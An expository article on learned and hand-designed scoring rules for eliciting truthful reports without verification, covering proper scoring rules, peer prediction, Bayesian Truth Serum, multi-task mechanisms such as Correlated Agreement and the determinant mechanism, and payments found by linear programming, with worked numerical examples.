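# Learned scoring rules for truthful reporting when answers cannot be checked

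## Rewarding honest reports when no answer can be checked

A scoring rule is a formula that converts a report into a payment. Designers choose the formula so that a person earns more, on average, by reporting what she believes than by reporting anything else. Scoring rules began in meteorology, and forecasting tournaments such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus now use them to evaluate forecasts. In both cases the outcome eventually becomes known, and anyone can compare it with the forecast.

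Many useful reports can't be checked against a known answer, such as a rating of a restaurant's service last Friday or a grade for a student essay. Payment for such a report has to depend on what other people report about the same thing. Researchers call this problem information elicitation without verification. The usual solutions are known as peer prediction, and researchers have derived most of their formulas by hand. A *learned scorer* is a payment rule in which data or numerical optimisation supplies at least one component. In most existing work, that component sits inside a hand-derived formula, and any proof that the rule rewards honesty comes from the formula.

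### Scoring a forecast against an outcome

Take a forecaster who believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability $q$. She announces a probability $p$, which may or may not be the same number, and receives $S(p,1)$ if it rains and $S(p,0)$ if it stays dry. Her expected payment is

$$S(p,q) = q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if no announcement gives her a higher expected score than $p=q$, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives her a lower one. Two strictly proper rules are common in the literature. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, pays $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The logarithmic rule pays $\ln p$ after rain and $\ln(1-p)$ after a dry day. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit,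 in 1950, and McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties to minimize, as most recent statistical work does. In peer prediction, scores are payments, so higher is better.

Suppose her belief is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, announcing 0.7 scores $1-0.3^2=0.91$ with probability 0.7 and $1-0.7^2=0.51$ with probability 0.3, for an expected score of 0.79. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging to 0.5 lowers the expected score to 0.75. In general, announcing $p$ gives an expected score of $0.79-(p-0.7)^2$, so she loses the square of the distance between her announcement and her belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected scores are −0.61 for announcing 0.7, −0.76 for 0.9 and −0.69 for 0.5. This rule has no limit on the penalty for false certainty, so an announcement of 1 followed by a dry day scores minus infinity.

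Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the payment were the probability she had placed on what happened, she would expect to earn $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of the more likely outcome.

All proper rules share one construction. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that a rule is proper exactly when some convex function $G$ generates it. (They require the scores to be finite, except that an event to which the forecaster gave probability zero may score minus infinity.) For a yes-or-no event the recipe is

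$$S(p,1)=G(p)+(1-p)\,G'(p),\qquad S(p,0)=G(p)-p\,G'(p).$$

Substituting these into the expected payment gives $G(p)+(q-p)\,G'(p)$, which is the height at $q$ of the tangent line to $G$ at $p$. A convex function lies on or above all its tangents, so this height is at most $G(q)$, and the forecaster maximizes the expected payment by announcing $q$. The quadratic rule comes from $G(p)=1-p(1-p)$ and the logarithmic rule from $G(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

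Strict propriety requires strict convexity. The zero-one score, which gives 1 when the outcome announced as more likely occurs, comes from $G(p)=\max(p,1-p)$, two straight pieces joined at one half. Announcements of 0.7 and 0.9 lie on the same straight piece and receive the same score whichever outcome occurs, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. The theorem also means that one can search for proper rules by searching over convex functions, so a neural network that can represent only convex functions can generate only proper rules.

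### Why paying for agreement fails

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) give some easily overlooked reasons why an outcome can be missing. Only the owner of a car knows how often it breaks down. A committee member with an effective veto over an applicant can always make the outcome agree with her rating by rating the applicant low.

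The natural substitute is to pay two people when their reports on the same thing match. Suppose two diners each leave a restaurant with a high or a low impression. A diner with a high impression assigns probability 0.8 to the other reporting "high", and a diner with a low impression assigns it 0.6. If a match pays 1, a diner with a low impression expects to earn 0.4 by reporting it and 0.6 by lying.

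Her impression did carry information. If the two diners are interchangeable, these figures imply that each has a high impression 75 per cent of the time, so the bad meal lowered her probability that the other diner had a high impression from 0.75 to 0.6, which is still above one half. Paying for agreement therefore discourages unusual reports, which are often the ones readers most need.

Miller and colleagues still compare each reporter with a peer, but they score her report as a forecast of the peer's report. A reporter's *signal* is what she privately observes, and the *prior* is the joint probability distribution of everyone's signals. An operator who knows the prior can work out what each signal implies about a peer. The operator therefore treats a report of "high" as a forecast that the peer will say "high" with probability 0.8, and a report of "low" as a forecast that the peer will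 say "high" with probability 0.6. The operator then scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, the diners' payments are as follows.

| Diner's report | Implied forecast of "high" | Payment if peer says "high" | Payment if peer says "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| "low" | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

A diner with a low impression now expects $0.6\times0.84+0.4\times0.64=0.76$ from honesty and 0.72 from lying. With a high impression she expects 0.84 from honesty and 0.80 from lying. The proof uses only propriety. If the peer reports honestly, the diner's belief about the peer's report is the forecast that her own signal implies, and a strictly proper rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who changes only her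 own report lowers her expected score.

The diner doesn't have to calculate any probabilities, but she has to trust the operator to calculate them well. In the original article's example of this calculation, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Good products produce a high signal 85 per cent of the time and bad ones 45 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a peer sees a high signal is 0.71 if the rater saw a high one and 0.54 if the rater saw a low one. Under the logarithmic rule, a rater who saw a low signal expects a score of −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying, even though lying would match the peer more often.

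Scaling the payments up or adding a constant to them doesn't change whether honesty pays more than lying, and Miller and colleagues use the scale to pay for effort. A diner who reports "high" without visiting the restaurant can expect 0.81, while one who visits and reports honestly averages 0.82. The visit gains her only 0.01, so if it costs her the equivalent of 0.05, the operator has to multiply all payments by more than five to make it worthwhile.

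The method can fail when the reporter knows something the operator does not. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who can also guess how computer scientists will judge a proposal. She can predict the next reviewer's report better than the operator's formula, so she will sometimes misreport her opinion to bring the forecast the formula derives from it closer to her own.

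### Equilibria that carry no information

A *strategy* is a reporter's rule for turning signals into reports, possibly with randomness. With two signals, the four deterministic strategies are honesty, consistent lying, always reporting "high" and always reporting "low". The last two are *uninformative* because the report does not depend on the signal.

They are also a serious problem for the scheme in the table. If every diner says "high" regardless, each receives 0.96, compared with an average of 0.82 when everyone is honest, and nobody gains by deviating alone. The best-paid equilibrium is therefore one where the operator learns nothing. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite proofs that every peer-prediction mechanism has some uninformative equilibrium. They also cite a proof that, with two reporters, two signals and a single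 task, any mechanism that collects only signals and makes honesty an equilibrium has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that with more reporters and two-valued signals, a well-chosen proper scoring rule and a slight modification of the scheme can in general make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. The choice of rule matters even though every proper rule makes honesty an equilibrium.

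It is less clear whether real people find these equilibria. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on the Mechanical Turk labour platform in which participants reported honestly more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. They add that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants about the honest equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative strategies caused no visible problems, but its participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder to converge on the same lazy one.

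### Many similar tasks

Another approach is the *multi-task setting*, in which each reporter answers several independent tasks that look alike beforehand, such as a batch of photographs to label, and the payment can use statistics across the batch. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this setting in 2013 to correct agreement pay. Their mechanism pays two reporters when they match on a shared task and subtracts the same amount when their reports on two unrelated tasks match. Under the diners' prior, honest reporters match 70 per cent of the time on the same restaurant and 62.5 per cent of the time on different ones, so they each earn an average of 0.075 per task. Two people who always say "high" match every time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

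Answering many tasks also gives reporters new ways to cheat. Analyses usually assume that a reporter applies the same rule to every task, which is called a consistent strategy. Shnayder and colleagues justify this assumption for a broad class of mechanisms by showing that, if reporters see the tasks in random order, varying the strategy from task to task earns no more than using the average of those strategies throughout. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) drops the assumption for DMI, a later multi-task mechanism, and lets a reporter look at all her signals before she fills in any answer, for instance to even out her share of "high" reports.

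### Grades of truthfulness

"Truthful" has several meanings in this literature, and much of the disagreement between papers is about which of them a mechanism achieves. The original peer-prediction method guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium. From here on, a mechanism is *truthful* if honesty is an equilibrium and no other strategy profile (one strategy for each reporter) pays anyone more. A flat fee meets this definition trivially. Lambert and Shoham's mechanism is a less trivial example, at least when honesty is compared only with other equilibria, because all its equilibria, including the honest one, pay the same, as Kong and colleagues describe it.

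An *informed truthful* mechanism also rewards honesty strictly more than any profile in which somebody ignores her signal. Shnayder and colleagues introduced this standard and a mechanism that meets it, Correlated Agreement, which rewards any pair of reports whose signals tend to occur together. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. For example, a reporter loses nothing by giving the same answer for two signals that are positively correlated with exactly the same peer signals.

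*Strongly truthful* mechanisms rule out those ties too. Under them, honest reporting earns strictly more than everything except a consistent relabelling, in which all reporters swap the names of the signals in the same way. The Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism is strongly truthful for two positively correlated signals. With more signals, it needs each signal to make every *other* signal less likely for a peer. Grades on a scale often violate that condition, since a colleague is more likely to give an essay two points out of five if the first marker gave it one. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses and found that the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. They regard informed truthfulness as enough for most practical purposes, because it rules out equilibria in which reporters skip the effort of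 forming an opinion and still earn as much as they would by reporting honestly. Once people have made that effort, they argue, it is reasonable to expect honest reports as long as no other equilibrium pays more.

Both mechanisms have provable guarantees, but Correlated Agreement requires the operator to know which signals are correlated. A *detail-free* mechanism doesn't need such advance knowledge of the prior. The detail-free version of Correlated Agreement estimates the correlations from the reports and is only *approximately truthful*, meaning that with high probability its payments come within a stated error of the guarantee. The error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. This version is already a learned scorer in a modest sense, because it learns the pattern of correlations from the reports, but its proof relies on a hand-derived formula and a bound on the estimation error.

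*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) lists one more grade, *dominant truthfulness*, under which honesty is a reporter's best strategy whatever the others do. The mechanism in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) is dominantly truthful for consistent strategies. Its reporters may hold different priors, provided they all know that the tasks are alike a priori.

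### What no payment rule can do without

Strict incentives for honesty have one precondition, *stochastic relevance*, which means that different signals lead a reporter to different beliefs about a peer's signal. Miller and colleagues present this condition as sufficient for their method, but it is also necessary under any payment rule.

Write $\pi(r,t)$ for the payment when she reports $r$ and her peer reports $t$. After signal $s$ she expects

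$$U(r\mid s)=\sum_t \Pr(t\mid s)\,\pi(r,t).$$

Her signal affects $U$ only through her belief about the peer. If signals $a$ and $b$ produce the same belief, then $U(r\mid a)=U(r\mid b)$ for every report $r$. Strict honesty would need $U(a\mid a)>U(b\mid a)$ and $U(b\mid b)>U(a\mid b)$, which contradict each other in this case. Changing the formula or training the model better does not help. Shnayder and colleagues merge the two signals so that reporters no longer have to tell them apart.

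Miller and colleagues prove that exact failures have probability zero among possible priors. Near-failures are the bigger worry in practice. Under the quadratic rule, a lie lowers the reporter's expected score by the square of the distance between the two implied forecasts. For the diners, this loss is $0.2^2=0.04$. If the forecasts had been 0.70 and 0.71, it would have been 0.0001, which a reporter's other motives could easily outweigh.

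### The parts that could be learned

The prior is the most obvious part to learn from data. Miller and colleagues already suggested estimating it from past ratings, by sorting old products into nine types with approval rates of roughly 10 to 90 per cent, in steps of 10, and counting the products of each type. The proof of truthful reporting still rests on the scoring rule, but it now holds only as far as the estimate is accurate.

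A designer can also use optimisation to choose the *scoring function*, which maps a pair of reports to a number, as the table above shows for the diners. The designer may choose the convex function that defines a proper rule, or fit the scoring function to the reports in a multi-task setting.

A third possibility is to learn the reference answer, which stands in for the missing outcome. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen use a randomly chosen peer's report as the reference answer, estimate how often such reports are wrong, and correct the score for that error rate. With enough tasks and reporters, and knowledge of which outcome is more likely beforehand, the corrected score equals in expectation the score a proper rule would give if the true outcome were known. A trained model's prediction could replace the peer's report, but its error rate would also need to be estimated.

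Finally, a computer can search for the whole payment rule. Jurca and Faltings did this with automated mechanism design, in which the designer writes down the incentive requirements and an algorithm finds payments that meet them. This approach gives up what Jurca and Faltings, as quoted by Kong and colleagues, call "the simplicity of specifying the payments through closed-form scoring rules". Its guarantee of honesty covers only the requirements that the designer wrote down.

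## Payment formulas designed by hand

The payment table for the two diners works only if the operator knows the prior. Most later mechanisms try to remove that requirement, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to do it. The first is to ask reporters how they expect other people to answer, as in Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum. The second is to give each reporter many similar tasks and use the pattern of answers across them, as in the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism and its successors. Each mechanism's proof shows which part of the formula it depends on, and therefore which parts could be learned without invalidating the proof.

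### Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, asks each respondent a single multiple-choice question, and also asks what share of respondents will pick each option. Write $\bar x_k$ for the share who picked option $k$ and $\bar y_k$ for the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. A respondent who picked $k$ and forecast the shares $y_1, y_2, \dots$ receives

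$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}\;+\;\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

The first term is the *information score*. It is positive when an answer is more common than the crowd had forecast. The sum is the *prediction score*, the logarithmic rule applied to the forecast. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The operator chooses the positive weight $\alpha$.

The diners' prior fits a town where 62.5 per cent of restaurants are good and please 90 per cent of their customers, while the rest are mediocre and please half of theirs. Suppose a very large crowd eats at one restaurant and everyone reports honestly. People with a high impression forecast that 80 per cent of reports will be "high", and people with a low impression forecast 60 per cent. If the restaurant is mediocre, half the crowd reports "low", but the geometric mean of the forecasts for "low" is 28 per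 cent. The information score is then 0.57 for "low" and −0.33 for "high". If the restaurant is good, "low" scores −0.76 and "high" scores 0.15.

A diner with a low impression thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the restaurant is mediocre. She expects an information score of 0.24 if she reports honestly and −0.21 if she lies, even though she still believes that most people will say "high". A diner with a high impression expects 0.03 if she reports honestly and −0.43 if she lies.

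The general proof comes down to the logarithmic rule again. Let $\omega$ be the true distribution of opinions in the crowd. If everyone else is honest, the information score for answer $k$ equals

$$\sum_j \bar x_j\,\ln\frac{\Pr(\omega\mid k,j)}{\Pr(\omega\mid j)}.$$

Picking answer $k$ therefore amounts to announcing the belief about $\omega$ of someone who holds opinion $k$ and has also heard one random peer's opinion $j$. The logarithmic rule gives the highest expected score for announcing one's actual belief, so a respondent does best by picking the opinion she holds.

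The operator doesn't need to know anything about the prior, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* calls this the first detail-free mechanism. But the respondents must all share the same prior, and Prelec's proof assumes there are infinitely many of them. Honest answers and forecasts then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected information score. If everybody says "high" and forecasts that everybody will, both scores are zero, while honest diners average an information score of 0.08.

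That comparison depends on the weight $\alpha$. Before the operator applies the weight, the crowd's average prediction score is the negative of its average information score. With $\alpha=1$ the payments therefore sum to zero whatever people do, and the crowd as a whole gains from honesty only if $\alpha$ is below 1.

Later designs do not need an infinite number of participants. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* mentions one by Kong and Schoenebeck that needs only six and pays them more when they all report honestly than in any other symmetric equilibrium. Participants in these designs must still provide forecasts. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that operators will adopt such designs, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

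### Dasgupta–Ghosh: agreement beyond chance

The multi-task mechanisms collect only answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism requires two reporters and at least three tasks. One task that both reporters have answered is the bonus task, and each reporter also has a different penalty task. Each reporter earns 1 if their answers to the bonus task match and loses 1 if their answers to the two penalty tasks match. Neither reporter may know in advance which tasks will be the bonus and penalty tasks.

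Suppose Ann and Ben each say whether there is a dog in eight photographs.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Ann and Ben agree on six of the eight photographs, a rate of 0.75. Of the 56 ways to pair one of Ann's answers with Ben's answer to a different photograph, 28 match, a rate of 0.5. Each earns $0.75-0.5=0.25$ per bonus task, averaged over the random choice of tasks.

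If Ann says "yes" to everything, she matches Ben on the five photographs where he said "yes", a rate of 0.625. She matches his answers to different photographs at the same rate, so she earns nothing. If both always say "yes", they also earn nothing, like the diners who always said "high".

One table can't establish an incentive, of course. Ann would have earned more, about 0.36, had she said "yes" to photograph 4, but she could not see Ben's answer. The proof concerns expected payments, and Shnayder and colleagues base theirs on a table they call the Delta matrix:

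$$\Delta_{ij}=\Pr(i,j)-\Pr(i)\Pr(j).$$

The entry is positive when signals $i$ and $j$ occur together on the same task more often than they would by chance. Let $S(r,r')$ be the scoring function, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise in this mechanism. If the reporters turn signals $i$ and $j$ into reports $F(i)$ and $G(j)$, each expects to earn

$$\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\,S\big(F(i),G(j)\big).$$

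Every row and column of $\Delta$ sums to zero, so a reporter who ignores her signal earns zero on average, whatever numbers the scoring function $S$ contains. Subtracting the penalty term is enough to guarantee this, so it would still hold if a computer had fitted $S$ to data.

The rest of the proof depends on choosing $S$ to pay for matching reports. With two positively correlated signals, the diagonal of $\Delta$ is positive and the other two entries are negative. Honest reporters therefore collect all the positive entries and none of the negative ones, and no strategy can earn more. The mechanism is then strongly truthful, and the operator needs to know only that the correlation is positive.

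### Correlated Agreement

With a scale of grades, some off-diagonal entries of $\Delta$ are also positive, and graders can exploit this under Dasgupta–Ghosh. If two graders both report "one" whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two, their expected pay rises by $\Delta_{12}+\Delta_{21}$.

Correlated Agreement keeps the bonus and penalty tasks and changes only the scoring function, setting $S(i,j)=1$ wherever $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. A one and a two now count as a match, so the graders have no reason to merge them. Honest reporters earn the sum of the positive entries of $\Delta$. No strategy profile can yield more, since every score is 0 or 1, and a reporter who ignores her signal still gets zero, which completes the proof of informed truthfulness.

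The operator has to know the sign of each entry of $\Delta$ but not its size. Reporters need only trust that the signs are right, and they may differ in skill as long as the same signs hold for every pair of them. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates that honesty is strictly best against an honest peer when no two rows and no two columns of the sign table are identical. Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 peer-assessment questions. In roughly half of them, no two grades had the same pattern of signs, so the mechanism is strongly truthful for those questions, except in some cases where the two graders relabel the grades in different ways.

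A more elaborate scoring function would not close the gap completely. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no choice of $S$ based only on the signs of $\Delta$ is strongly truthful for a wider range of priors. Even knowing $\Delta$ in full is sometimes not enough. In their example, there are three signals, two of them similar, and three possible deviations: one reporter swaps the similar signals, both reporters report the first similar signal whenever they see either, or both report the second whenever they see either. The scoring function has nine entries, and no choice of them makes all three deviations pay less than honesty. The same is true of entries found by training if the payment keeps the bonus-minus-penalty form.

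### Estimating the signs from the reports

In the detail-free version of Correlated Agreement, the operator

1. splits the tasks at random into two halves, A and B;
2. counts how often each pair of reports occurs on the same task in B, and how often each report occurs overall;
3. subtracts the product of the overall frequencies from the joint frequency, which gives an estimate of $\Delta$, and keeps only the signs;
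4. pays for the tasks in A with those signs, and pays for the tasks in B with signs estimated from A.

Because of the split, nobody's answer to a task affects the scoring function that the operator applies to that task. Reporters can still influence the signs through their answers to the other half, but Shnayder and colleagues show that even reporters who could choose the signs and then report however they liked would earn no more than honest reporters earn under the true signs. The only risk is that honest reporters get a wrong sign by chance. A wrong sign for entry $(i,j)$ changes their expected pay by $|\Delta_{ij}|$, and the operator is most likely to get the sign wrong when $\Delta_{ij}$ is close to zero.

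With $n$ possible signals, a number of tasks proportional to $n^3\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ is enough to guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that no strategy profile earns over $\epsilon$ more than honest reporting. Going from two signals to five multiplies the number of tasks needed by about sixteen, and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

This mechanism takes only $n^2$ signs from the data, and its designer fixes the rest of the payment rule by hand. The pairing mechanism has a similar structure but learns a whole scoring function instead of a table of signs, so the difference between designed and learned rules is a matter of degree.

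### The determinant mechanism

Yuqing Kong's mechanism in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* avoids the estimation altogether. Two or more people answer at least $2C$ similar questions, each with $C$ options. The operator divides the questions into two groups of at least $C$ and, for each pair of people, counts how often each combination of answers occurs in each group. The payment is the determinant of one table of counts multiplied by the determinant of the other, summed over all peers. Ann and Ben's tables, with Ann's answers in the rows and "yes" first, are

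$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for photographs 1–4},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for photographs 5–8}.$$

Both determinants are 2, so each person earns 4. If Ann always says "yes", the bottom row of each table is all zeros, so the payment is zero. Payments from the two mechanisms can be compared by sign and by whether they are zero, but not by size.

| Reports | Dasgupta–Ghosh, per bonus task | Determinant mechanism, whole batch |
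|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.25 | 4 |
| Ann always says "yes" | 0 | 0 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0 | 0 |
| Ann swaps "yes" and "no" | −0.25 | 4 |
| Both swap "yes" and "no" | 0.25 | 4 |

The determinant mechanism (fourth row) rewards any stable relation between two people's answers, including consistent disagreement, so the operator doesn't need to know whether their tastes are alike. But this also means Ann loses nothing by swapping her answers.

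Let $U$ be the matrix of joint probabilities of the two people's signals. The expected determinant of a table of counts is proportional to $\det U$. The two groups are independent because they contain different tasks, so the expected payment is proportional to $(\det U)^2$. (Squaring the determinant from a single group would not give this average.) If a reporter garbles her signals, she multiplies $U$ by a matrix $T$ of probabilities, and $\det(TU)=\det T\,\det U$. $\det T$ lies between −1 and 1 and reaches those limits only when $T$ relabels the signals. Garbling therefore never raises the expected payment, whatever the peer does, so the mechanism is dominantly truthful. It is also informed truthful. Both proofs assume consistent strategies.

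For yes-or-no questions, the expected payments of both mechanisms depend on $\det U$. The diners' $\det U$ is 0.0375, and their expected Dasgupta–Ghosh payment is twice that, 0.075. The determinant mechanism's expected payment is proportional to the square of $\det U$. A diner who reports half of her low impressions as "high" therefore loses half of her expected pay under Dasgupta–Ghosh and three quarters under the determinant mechanism.

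The payments are very noisy, though. The operator can divide the eight photographs into a first and a second group of four in 70 ways. With the same reports, Ann earns 4 under 24 of these divisions, loses 4 under 12 and gets nothing under the other 34, for an average of 0.69. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, point out that the payment depends on the order of the tasks. For yes-or-no reports, they derive a formula that doesn't depend on the order, and prove that it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of $(\det U)^2$ from a fixed number of tasks.

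### How much freedom the formulas leave

Kong and Schoenebeck introduced the *mutual information* approach, in which the operator pays an estimate of a measure that is zero for independent reports and never increases when a reporter garbles her signal. The squared determinant is one such measure. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, is another, but no formula applied to a fixed number of tasks equals it exactly on average.

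Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, constructs a family of measures called volume mutual information. They measure how informative a joint distribution is by the volume of all the distributions that garbling can produce from it. The designer can weight some regions of that space more heavily than others, and one weighting gives the determinant measure. Kong uses this freedom to encourage effort. With unlimited tasks, the best payment for that purpose is a fixed sum if the reports are informative enough and nothing otherwise. Suitable weightings approximate this threshold with finitely many tasks. One could optimise the weighting without invalidating the proof of honesty, since every distribution that garbling can produce lies inside the volume already counted.

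With few tasks, however, there is almost nothing to optimise. Aznag and colleagues prove that when two people answer yes-or-no questions, the only measure with these properties that can be estimated exactly from three tasks or fewer is one that is always zero. With four or five tasks, the only other options are the squared determinant and rescaled versions of it, and with six, more measures become possible.

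*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to more options. With $n$ options for each person, $2n$ tasks are necessary and sufficient, and the expected payment must contain $(\det U)^2$ as a factor. The expected payment is therefore zero whenever the determinant is zero, which can happen even when the signals are related. In one of the paper's examples, the three signals can be read as "like", "dislike" and "no opinion". A person who likes something expects a peer to like it with probability 1/2, dislike it with probability 1/6 and have no opinion with probability 1/3. A person with no opinion expects each answer with probability 1/3. The three signals lead to three different beliefs, so stochastic relevance holds, but the determinant is zero and honest reporters earn nothing on average. Correlated Agreement would pay them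 1/9 per task if the operator knew the signs.

When one person gives five-star ratings and the other a thumbs up or down, the person with five options must have an expected payment of zero. These theorems apply to any payment rule, including one computed by a trained network, so a learned rule can avoid this limit only by giving up exactness, validity for every prior, or the fixed number of tasks. Aznag and colleagues give up the fixed number of tasks. They use the quadratic scoring rule to build a measure that works for any numbers of options and needs fewer than three tasks on average, although a particular payment may require many more.

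### Agreement on rankings

Paying for plain agreement failed for the diners because the prior favoured "high". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, study a setting where the prior favours no particular answer. Each person ranks a set of items, such as conference submissions or answers from a chatbot. For every pair of items, she gains a point for each peer who puts them in the same order and loses a point for each peer who puts them in the opposite order. Her score is a rescaled version of the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. If Ann ranks three essays A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns one point.

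The operator doesn't have to estimate anything or know any numbers from the prior, but the signals must satisfy an assumption called Bayesian stochastic order consistency. The items must be interchangeable before anyone looks at them, so nobody has a reason to expect A to beat B. Each person's noise must affect all items in the same way, and her signals must be more likely to put any two items in their true order than in the reverse. If Ann then finds A better than B, she has no other reason to favor either item, so she expects Ben to be more likely to find A better too. The assumption allows people to differ in accuracy, and standard statistical models of rankings, including those of Mallows and Thurstone, satisfy it.

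Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium in an unusually strong sense, called stochastically dominant truthfulness. When peers are honest, an honest ranking has at least as good a chance as any other of reaching every possible payment level. The guarantee therefore also holds for reporters who are averse to risk and students who care only about reaching a certain grade. Chen and colleagues prove it by taking any dishonest ranking and swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, one pair at a time, until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison, and the peers are more likely to support the corrected order than the old one.

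Participants can still all receive the maximum by submitting the same fixed ranking, because all pairs then agree. The operator can prevent this by showing each person the items under randomly shuffled labels, so that "item 1 first" means something different to everyone. Among strategies that don't depend on the labels, the mechanism is strongly truthful, and only reversing all the rankings earns as much as honest reporting.

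Chen and colleagues simulated 25 people ranking 30 items under both the Mallows and the Thurstone model. Honest rankings were more likely to bring at least any given payment, as the theorem predicts. In the Thurstone simulations, noisier reporting also reduced the expected payment more sharply, relative to the payment's variability, than under six alternatives, including the determinant mechanism. The simulated data came from models that satisfy the theorem's assumption, so a more informative test of the rule without it used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Payments for people's actual rankings were mostly higher than for random ones, but not at every level.

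The assumption also rules out signals other than the intended one. Reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions may agree closely without reading anything, and the mechanism would pay them for it. Shnayder and colleagues describe the same weakness in multi-task mechanisms, where people labelling images could report the colour of the top-left pixel. In Correlated Agreement, this earns them less than reporting the intended signal as long as the intended signal has the larger sum of positive entries in $\Delta$, but two people can agree perfectly on a pixel's colour.

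## Computing or training a payment rule under truthfulness constraints

Designing a mechanism by hand means choosing a formula and then proving that it rewards honesty. In *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (2006), Jurca and Faltings instead wrote the conditions for honest reporting as inequalities and had a computer find the cheapest payments that satisfied them. Witkowski (2010), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, applied their method to online auction sites.

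### The cheapest payments that reward honesty

Take two diners in a new town. After a high impression, a diner expects the other to report "high" with probability 0.8, and after a low impression with probability 0.4. Write $\pi(r,t)$ for the payment to a diner who reports $r$ when her peer reports $t$, with H for "high" and L for "low". Suppose nobody could gain more than 1 from outside by lying, for instance through a bribe from a rival restaurant. Honesty should then pay at least 1 more than lying:

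$$0.8\,[\pi(H,H)-\pi(L,H)]+0.2\,[\pi(H,L)-\pi(L,L)]\ge 1,$$
$$0.4\,[\pi(L,H)-\pi(H,H)]+0.6\,[\pi(L,L)-\pi(H,L)]\ge 1.$$

The operator can't fine diners, so no payment may be negative. Among tables that meet these conditions, the operator wants the one with the lowest expected cost. The cost and the conditions are linear in the four payments, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

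The optimal rule pays 2 when both diners say "high", 3 when both say "low", and nothing for a mismatch. A diner with a high impression expects 1.6 from honesty and 0.6 from lying, while a diner with a low impression expects 1.8 from honesty and 0.8 from lying. If the diners are interchangeable, these beliefs imply that two thirds of impressions are high, so the average payment for an honest report is about 1.67.

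The quadratic rule gives the same incentives but costs more. Under it, a lie costs the diner $0.4^2=0.16$, so the operator would have to multiply all payments by 6.25 to reach a margin of 1, and an honest report would then cost the operator 5.08. Much of that money is unnecessary, because the operator can subtract from each payment an amount that depends only on the peer's report without changing which report is best. Subtracting as much as possible while keeping every payment non-negative leaves exactly the payments of 2 and 3.

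Witkowski allows a separate margin for each lie and adds a participation constraint, so that the expected payment also covers the effort of filling in the form. In the diners' case, this constraint has no effect until the effort costs more than 1.6. Raising the margin against a false "low" by one unit adds 1 to the average cost of a report, and raising the margin against a false "high" by one unit adds 0.67.

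The program has a solution exactly when the two beliefs differ, which is the stochastic relevance condition. It can fail on Witkowski's auction sites. If all buyers already know how often a seller cheats, a buyer learns nothing about the next buyer's experience from her own bad one, and no payments can work. A small chance that the seller is a type who always cooperates is enough to link the two experiences. Payments may still have to be large, because they grow in inverse proportion to the gap between the beliefs. For beliefs of 0.71 and 0.70, the same margin of 1 would require payments of 59 and 141.

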